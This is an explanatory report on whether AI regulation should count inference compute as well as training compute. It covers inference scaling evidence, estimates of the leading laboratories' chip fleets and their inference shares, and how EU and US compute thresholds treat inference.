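# Governing AI inference and deployment compute

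## What inference compute is and why rules have attached to training

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as an answer in a chat window, a page of code, or the next step in a software agent's task. Inference compute is the computation used to do this, for a single task or in total. Governments that have written rules based on computing power have mostly aimed them at training. These rules set a training-compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a developer must notify an authority or test the model for dangers. Researchers are increasingly asking whether oversight should also or instead cover the computing power used to run models after training. The answer depends largely on how far training determines what a model can do, and how much more it can do afterwards with more computation per task.

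### Training, post-training and inference

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, adjusting the parameters along the way to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples, human ratings of its answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software reinforces whatever led to good answers.

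Post-training used to take much less compute than pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%. A year later, xAI had reportedly used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). After post-training, the parameters stay fixed, and any use of the model is inference.

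FLOP counts floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that make up a computation, and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For a dense transformer, the standard design of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, use two approximations:

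- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

The 2 reflects one multiplication and one addition per parameter as a token passes through the model. Training takes three times as much compute per token because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

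Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens with it takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a unit of capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at peak. At that speed, a single chip would need a century for the training run and less than a tenth of a second for the answer. Real workloads run well below peak, but the ratio between the two times is of the same order.

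Setting the two formulas equal shows that total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For this model, that means 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular model can reach that volume, and Villalobos and Atkinson observe that inference over a model's lifetime often uses far more compute than its training did.

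Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so both formulas should count only these active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compares in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time, so a token takes about 10^10 FLOP, not the 2.3 × 10^11 that the full count would suggest. Compute per token is proportional to model size only at short context lengths (Epoch AI, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*), so formulas based on model size underestimate the compute used on long documents.

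### How a fixed model does better with more inference

The simplest way to get better answers from a finished model is to let it write out its reasoning before it answers. Each token of reasoning takes about as much compute as a token of the answer, so a chain of reasoning 30 times longer takes about 30 times as much compute. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that make good use of such chains, starting with OpenAI's o1.

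Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) estimates how much of the improvement comes from the extra training and how much from the longer chains of reasoning. It compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model Ord took to be its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Ord estimated that it would have scored only 6 points higher had it used no more tokens than the base model, and attributed the other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, to longer reasoning. That share was 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on competition mathematics. These figures come from one pair of models from one company, both now old. They also somewhat overstate the contribution of inference, because the extra training taught the model to use long chains productively.

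In repeated sampling, the user runs the model many times on one problem and keeps the best result. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. Real attempts tend to fail in the same ways, so the gain is usually smaller. The user also needs a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, such as a test suite for a program or a checker for a formal proof.

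An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, passes the model's outputs to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back to the model. One user request can set off a long series of model calls, and the compute it uses depends on how the agent's builder wrote this loop. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the capability of such a system lies as much in the surrounding software as in the model.

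### How far inference can stand in for training

Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, and their estimates vary with the task. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times more inference could make up for about 10 times less training. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times more inference might make up for about 100 times less training. They had seen the largest substitution, 100,000 to a million times more inference for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training, only in coding problems and formal mathematics, where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm. Combining techniques helps less than one might hope, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

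Ord draws on this work for his own summary: 10 times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, with gains that often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. An earlier version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), puts the exchange as a formula, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

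effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times more inference is then worth about 5 times more pre-training (10^0.7). In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference. That is roughly consistent with this ratio, but it assumes the gains don't level off across four orders of magnitude of inference.

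The newest test of the exchange rate suggests that making up for less training takes much more inference compute. In a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla compared models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they had used. Models needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on the graduate science questions, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. That probably still overstates the extra compute, since models with less training tend to be smaller and use less compute per token. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave three years earlier.

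Scores also levelled off as token budgets grew in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training scored higher at any given budget. On most of the benchmarks, though, later releases could use more tokens before their scores stopped improving. The data pool models from different developers and dates, so they support only a rough estimate of the rate.

This makes a training threshold less precise for a regulator, but still meaningful. On these estimates, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute could match a model at the threshold on many tasks, but would cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. A model trained with a thousandth of the threshold compute could probably do so only on tasks where answers are easy to check.

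### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord distinguishes two ways a developer can use the extra inference compute, and each creates a different problem for a rule that applies only to training runs.

Inference compute at deployment is the computation used to serve a request. Using more of it can make a model more capable without changing its training compute, so a model that fell below a training threshold can later perform like one above it. Ord expects this to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where someone can pay for about 100,000 times more inference. Scarce chips limit how widely anyone can do this, because the same hardware can handle only a hundredth as many tasks if each takes 100 times more inference, but that limit may not stop someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

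Inference during training is computation that a developer uses to run a model in order to build a better one. In the simplest form, the model generates proofs or programs, software checks them, and the good ones become training data. A more ambitious version repeats a cycle in which the developer improves a model's results with extra inference, then trains a new model to produce those results directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games with a search procedure that called the model thousands of times, then trained the model to predict what the search would find. After 40 days its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players, and the model reached 3,055 without the search. Ord cautions that nobody outside the laboratories had seen this succeed with language models, and that the process may stall early.

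If it did succeed, a rule that counted only pre-training would miss much of what made the model capable. The EU's rule is broader, since a recital to its AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data before release. Ansari's claim that the EU threshold does not address inference is therefore too strong, though it is fair for inference after release. But Ord reads the threshold as requiring oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market, which would let a company improve its best model several times over before anyone outside knew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes more broadly that the line between training and inference may cease to be a reliable boundary for governance.

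### Why regulators chose training

Regulators had good reasons for starting with training. Frontier training runs are large and happen in few places. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that these runs need thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry data centres, and that only a handful of companies make those chips. Regulators can count the chips and deny access to them, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.

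Training compute is also a single number that a developer can estimate before the run begins and report before release. Heim and Koessler add that it correlates with capability, that outsiders such as compute providers can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. Developers can't give a comparable number for inference in advance, because the total depends on how people later use the model.

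Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment to be part of any regime, but not to be enough for the most severe risks. They reason that a single copy of a model needs relatively little compute to run, which makes it hard to find, and that thieves could run stolen copies out of any regulator's reach. Even a few outputs could do enormous damage if they helped someone design a pathogen. Training compute is still not a good measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

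The EU's threshold is in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

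The US federal government set a reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which it has since revoked. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached at the time. It also required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, whether the owner meant to train models or run them. California's SB 53 keeps the 10^26 figure in state law, alongside a revenue test, though a presidential order of December 2025 seeks to limit enforcement of state AI laws, as Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes.

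### The chain of actors

Training has one obvious party to regulate, the developer, but inference involves several, and the proposed policy instruments apply to different ones. A compute provider rents out processors and is often also the company that owns them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this rental market outside China. A model provider runs a model on the rented chips and sells access to it, usually through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. An application builder uses that access to make a product, and a user types requests into it.

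| Instrument | Who carries it out | Whose activity it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Developer, usually also the model provider | The developer, before release |
| Threshold that counts inference, users or revenue | Model provider | The model provider, as use grows |
| Workload monitoring | Chip owner or compute provider | Whoever runs models on the chips |
| Outside verification | Chip owner or compute provider, with an outside checker | Anyone who makes claims about what the chips ran |
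| Customer screening | Compute provider or model provider | Renters of chips, application builders, users |
| Rate limit | Model provider | Application builders and users |
| Serving cap | Chip owner, compute provider or model provider | All inference by a system, company or country |

One company can own several of these links. Google owns chips, rents them out, trains models and sells access to them, so several instruments could apply to it at once. A user with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, without a model provider, so instruments that rely on a provider cannot reach that user. Checks designed for training customers are also hard to apply to inference. Ansari notes that training customers are typically large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent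 by other programs.

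## How much AI compute goes to inference and who controls it

A regulator who wants to act on inference needs to know how much computing power goes into it and which companies decide what runs, but neither is public. AI companies seldom disclose how many chips they use, and say even less about how they divide them between research and serving customers. Much of the best outside evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware. Its estimates of how many chips each company has are fairly good, but its estimates of how those chips are used are much weaker.

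### The fleets of the five leading laboratories

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
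| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures cover all the chips a laboratory had available for research, training and inference, whether owned or rented. Epoch does not model how heavily the chips were used, so an idle chip counts as much as one running at full capacity.

OpenAI's figure is the firmest of the larger ones, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year it added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia had sold them a few months earlier. Suppose a company adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts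 each and a million older A100s that need 1,000. Epoch would count 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, or 40,000 of each chip. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled.

The main uncertainty in this method is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment, which Epoch thinks is very likely, or also include cooling and other overheads. If they include overheads, the fleet was only a little over a million H100-equivalents. A second method, based on spending, gives some support to the first estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which would rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the going prices. The two methods agree less well for 2024 (506,000 from spending, 384,000 from power), though their ranges overlap.

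Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Roughly half of this was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the newest Nvidia chips, but raising Trainium's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, so a total above a million is plausible.

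The estimates for Google and Meta involve more guesswork because both companies use much of their huge fleets for other things. Epoch estimates Google's working fleet at 3.42 million H100-equivalents. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of that half, mainly to serve Gemini models to business customers, and 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of the fleet, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Epoch estimates that Meta's AI laboratory uses between 33% and 80% of the company's fleet, a range Epoch calls "pretty rough".

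SpaceXAI's figure is more certain because nearly all its chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has published details about both. The median in Epoch's documentation is slightly higher, at 635,000.

### What share of compute goes to inference

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, with a larger share going to research in 2024. The estimate is based on reported spending. About $8 billion, half of OpenAI's cloud bill, went to research and training, which Epoch AI converts to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Treating the spending split as a compute split assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing for both purposes. The split in computing power would be different if OpenAI serves customers on older or cheaper chips than its researchers use.

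There is less evidence for the others. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, so inference took less than half. Google's accounts weakly suggest that DeepMind used on the order of a million H100-equivalents for research, which would leave around 600,000 for inference. Epoch gives no split for Meta's lab or SpaceXAI.

Even a reliable figure for one company is easy to misread, because people quote shares of quite different totals. Half of OpenAI's fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since chips take months to install. OpenAI's inference therefore looks large or small depending on the comparison:

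| Total | OpenAI's inference as a share of it, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 50% |
| OpenAI's own fleet | About 50%, if a dollar buys the same compute for research and inference |
| AI chips running worldwide | 5–7% |
| AI chips sold worldwide | About 4% |

Shares of spending are particularly unreliable for comparing companies. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet by the end of the year it apparently had about three-quarters as much power and two-thirds as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI. It may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. Google pays even less because it designs its own chips and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch thinks DeepMind's costs may be less than half of what an outside customer pays for Nvidia chips.

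None of Epoch's estimates supports multiplying the world's stock of chips by two-thirds to get a number of "inference chips", as some commentators do. The fraction comes from a common claim that inference takes about two-thirds of all AI compute, up from a third in 2023. Epoch's medians for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the world's working chips if 16 million were running. If half of the laboratories' compute went to inference, about 77% of everyone else's would also have to go to inference to reach two-thirds overall. That is possible, since recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models all run constantly. But Epoch does not break down how the rest of the world uses its chips, and a total that includes the ranking of Instagram posts is a poor measure of inference by the language models that most proposed rules are meant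 for.

The word "inference" can also mean different things. Epoch uses it for serving a product to users and counts everything else as research. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of a released model, so dividing compute into training and inference leaves out a large category. Some of that research involves running finished or half-finished models, for instance to produce training data. The share of compute used to run models for any purpose is therefore probably higher than the share used to serve customers, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

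### Why operations per second understate the growth of inference capacity

The H100-equivalent counts only peak operations per second. It is a reasonable measure for training but a poorer one for inference, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows by examining what the hardware does.

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. The chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. During decoding, the chips produce the answer one token at a time. Before each new token, they must read the model's parameters and the stored results from memory, and the speed of the memory is usually the limit. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the parameters alone take up 500 gigabytes. An operator serving hundreds of users at once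 can use each read of the parameters for all of them, but each user's stored results are separate and grow with the length of the conversation or document.

Epoch estimated how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could have run this model, after adjusting its calculation to fit 111 real test runs. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the chips could have produced about 20 billion output tokens per second. The estimate fell to 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 tokens, and to 500 million, one-fortieth of the first figure, with inputs of 128,000. Software agents tend to make long requests because they send the history of the task with each one.

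Epoch has since built an index to compare chips on this kind of work. Jason Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the method. Growth is measured from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for inference capacity. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. Memory size, memory speed and the connections between chips all affect the result.

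Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026 these chips supplied about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but only 50% of its peak computing power. One GB300 can do as much of this work as eight H200s, the improved version of the H100. The index measures theoretical capacity. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure. Growth should slow, because the move to Blackwell was an unusually large step. Epoch expects the next one, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, to multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2.

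The fleet sizes in the first table are only a rough guide to how much inference each company could do, because a laboratory with many Blackwell chips can serve more agents than one with the same number of H100-equivalents in older hardware. A regulator who tracked only operations per second would have missed more than half of the past year's growth in inference capacity.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

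The design and ownership of AI hardware are both highly concentrated, though to different degrees. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of total AI compute, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. According to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total.

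Use of AI compute is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the five leading laboratories together probably used under half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10–15%. The later median estimates support this if chips take about three months to install. If installation takes six months, only 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the five laboratories' share would have been about 51%. That figure is probably too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates of DeepMind's and Meta's compute.

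Only Google and Meta appear on both lists. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent much of theirs to others. These arrangements can also change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's two Memphis data centres, and part of the other for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which had previously run a direct competitor's models. Epoch AI reports that Google, the largest owner, has agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026. Meta has deals with four cloud companies. A register of chip owners would have shown none of these changes, because ownership stayed the same.

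The laboratories' share of the world's AI compute is likely to rise. OpenAI quadrupled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch presents this as a naïve extrapolation, and the money and chips it would require may not be available. The supply of new chips is now growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

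According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggling makes the Chinese share hard to measure. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of the country's total.

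### When a cloud company serves another company's model

Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but who controls the chips depends on the arrangement. In an ordinary rental, the laboratory decides what runs on the chips and can move them between research and customers. A cloud company can also sell access to a laboratory's model as one of its own products. Microsoft does this with GPT models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do the same with Claude. Epoch AI notes that the laboratory may then lack operational control because, for example, it can't take those chips back for research.

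Anthropic and OpenAI have different financial arrangements for models hosted by cloud companies. Anthropic pays for the compute, counts all customer payments as its own revenue, and gives the cloud company a share. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used. It received 20% of the revenue until 2026, and has received no share of Microsoft's sales since the two companies renegotiated in April of that year. Epoch assigns compute according to these arrangements, so it includes cloud-hosted Claude in Anthropic's fleet and probably leaves Microsoft-hosted GPT out of OpenAI's. It estimates that this choice could change either company's total by 10–25%.

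The effect is larger for inference alone. At the top of Epoch's September estimate, Microsoft used about 435,000 H100-equivalents to host OpenAI models, a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI used about 870,000 for its own inference. On those figures, Microsoft ran a third of all inference on OpenAI's models, and for that share it was the model provider and OpenAI only the developer. A rule that measured only the computers OpenAI pays for would leave it out.

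Anthropic's hosted share is probably smaller. It reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. Epoch believes these payments were 20% to 40% of the sales they came from, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and it uses an estimate of roughly $1 billion. That is a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from inference. Because most of Anthropic's compute went to research, hosted inference is only about 10% of its total compute. Four months earlier, Epoch had estimated roughly 25%, so these figures are still quite uncertain.

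### Independent hosts of open-weight models

Companies can also sell access to open-weight models they did not develop. NVIDIA names Baseten, DeepInfra and Together AI as leading providers that serve models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it sells them chips and has an interest in promoting them. Together AI also supplies inference to Cursor, a popular coding tool. NVIDIA does not say how much traffic any of them handles, and there seem to be no reliable public figures on how traffic is divided between these hosts and the large model providers.

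Token counts give limited evidence of how inference compute is divided among providers. Google has said it processes about 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process around 5 billion, which would give Google about a quarter. Google's share of inference compute could be smaller, since many of its tokens probably come from short search summaries, which need far less compute per token than long agentic tasks. There is no breakdown of the other 3.8 billion tokens per second, which include those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the independent hosts.

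## Counting inference compute in regulatory thresholds

A law that counted inference would have to specify which inference it counts and over what period. The EU already counts the inference a developer runs to make training data, but neither the EU nor the American state laws count inference after release. Counting that would require choosing a unit, such as a single task, a customer's monthly use or a model's lifetime total. With most of these units, a threshold as high as today's training thresholds would cover either almost nobody or every popular service.

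### What current rules count

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, which includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission (2025) explained how to apply this in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

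As a general rule, the provider counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a model is trained on synthetic data that is not public, the provider must count the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute used to generate all 100.

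The provider can leave out:

- inference that produced publicly accessible synthetic data
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- experiments that improve later models only through what the researchers learned from them
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

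The rules in the Commission's annex on counting compute seem to cover most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, although the annex never mentions the technique by name. Any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. The attempts a model generates during this training are in effect private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count as well. Training the reward model is exempt, but running it is not on the list of exemptions, so under the general rule the provider should probably count it.

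A model's compute total can depend heavily on whether a rule counts the inference used to generate training data. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) estimates that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

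Their study, written for the Commission's research centre, proposed a narrower rule than the one the Commission adopted. It would count generated data only when the data depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did, and leave out data that could just as well train other models. One reason was that a developer might keep one sample in ten or one in a hundred, so there is no standard amount of compute per useful sample. The Commission's rule doesn't need one, because the provider can multiply the number of chips by the running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. But its exemption for public data creates an odd incentive, since a company near the threshold could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

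Running a model for users after release does not add to that model's compute count, however large its reasoning budget becomes. If the provider used the model's answers as private training data for a new model, the compute used to generate them would count towards the new model.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act counts the inference that serves customers. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards its 10^26 threshold, but does not mention synthetic data. The RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, combined the same 10^26 figure with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Later amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

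### What each unit would catch

| What the rule adds up | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Very long single answers | Work split across several requests |
| One task, including all of an agent's model calls | Long agent runs and heavy repeated sampling | Divided tasks, and dangerous work that needs few tokens |
| One customer's use in a month | Large buyers and resellers | Customers with several accounts, and anyone with their own chips |
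| A model's lifetime inference | Every popular or long-lived model | New models, and scattered copies of open-weight models |
| Training plus lifetime inference | The same services, slightly sooner | New models below the training threshold, and scattered copies |

A model with 10^11 active parameters illustrates the scale of each count. At two operations per parameter, it uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, ignoring the extra compute needed for long contexts. The example also assumes an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

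A request that uses 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A task that uses a million tokens takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is one 50-millionth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A single task would need 50 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, which would cost $500 million.

Even the cases that worry critics of training thresholds use far less compute per task than the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the operator relies on repeated sampling and long reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for reasoning tasks imply that replacing that much training would take 100 to 1,000 times more inference. A million-token task would then use up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP, still 50,000 times below the EU threshold, so a per-task rule set at training scale would not catch operators who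 substitute inference for training.

A regulator could set the per-task limit much lower, such as at 10^19 FLOP. That is 50 million tokens, or $500 of use, and would catch agents that work on a codebase for days. But the count would be the same for a company looking for flaws in its own software and an attacker looking for flaws in someone else's. Someone would have to examine the purpose of each task over the limit, and there could be very many of them. The operator could also avoid the limit by having the agent save its notes and start a new task.

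It is also hard to set a good threshold for a monthly count of each customer's compute. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP is 5 billion tokens, or $50,000 a month, and many ordinary software companies might pass it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is $500 million a month, so the rule would apply only to a few of the largest buyers. Many of those would be resellers, and the rule would not reach their customers. A monthly count is still more useful than a per-request count for finding someone who spreads a large project over thousands of requests, if they all come from one account.

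A lifetime total has the opposite problem. On the estimates in the previous section, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second each and 10% utilisation, they would perform:

870,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s

These are 8-bit operations, but the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. The fleet would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 16 hours and 10^26 in less than a week. It serves several models, but even a model with 1% of the traffic would pass 10^25 in a little over two months. A small company serving an open-weight model on 1,000 H100s at the same utilisation would pass 10^25 in about 19 months.

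A model's lifetime total of inference compute mostly measures how popular the model is and how long it has been available. A regulator who wants to regulate popular models could count users instead, which is simpler. The total also gives no early warning, because it is zero when a model is released, which is when officials most need to know what the model can do. Nobody could calculate the total for an open-weight model, since thousands of operators may be running copies.

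### Combining training and inference

The simplest combined rule would add inference compute to training compute and keep the present threshold. For a popular model, the amount of training compute would soon stop mattering. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, would cross that threshold after eight hours on OpenAI's inference fleet.

A better combined measure would convert the largest inference budget available for a task into an equivalent amount of training. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and lets customers use 100 times the normal amount of inference per task. Under Forethought's formula, those two orders of magnitude of inference are equal to 1.4 orders of magnitude of training, a factor of 25, so the model would count as 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks would put the total anywhere from 3 × 10^25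 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company could be on either side of California's threshold depending on which estimate the regulator chose. The regulator would also have to define a normal budget, and the conversion would become less accurate as the gains from extra inference levelled off. The measure seems too uncertain for a legal trigger, though it could help officials choose which models to examine first.

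Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests counting all the compute used in a model's development and deployment to decide whether it is a frontier model. He would also require cloud providers to watch for inference compute that exceeds the model's cumulative training compute by a set amount. Unless the customer was trusted or authorised, the provider would report this use and the regulator could investigate.

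Caputo does not specify whether the cloud provider would add up the inference of everyone who uses a model or only that of one customer, and the results would be very different. If it added up everyone's use, every successful model would cross the threshold. The proposal's effect would then depend mostly on who qualified for the trusted-party exemption, which would make it a form of customer screening.

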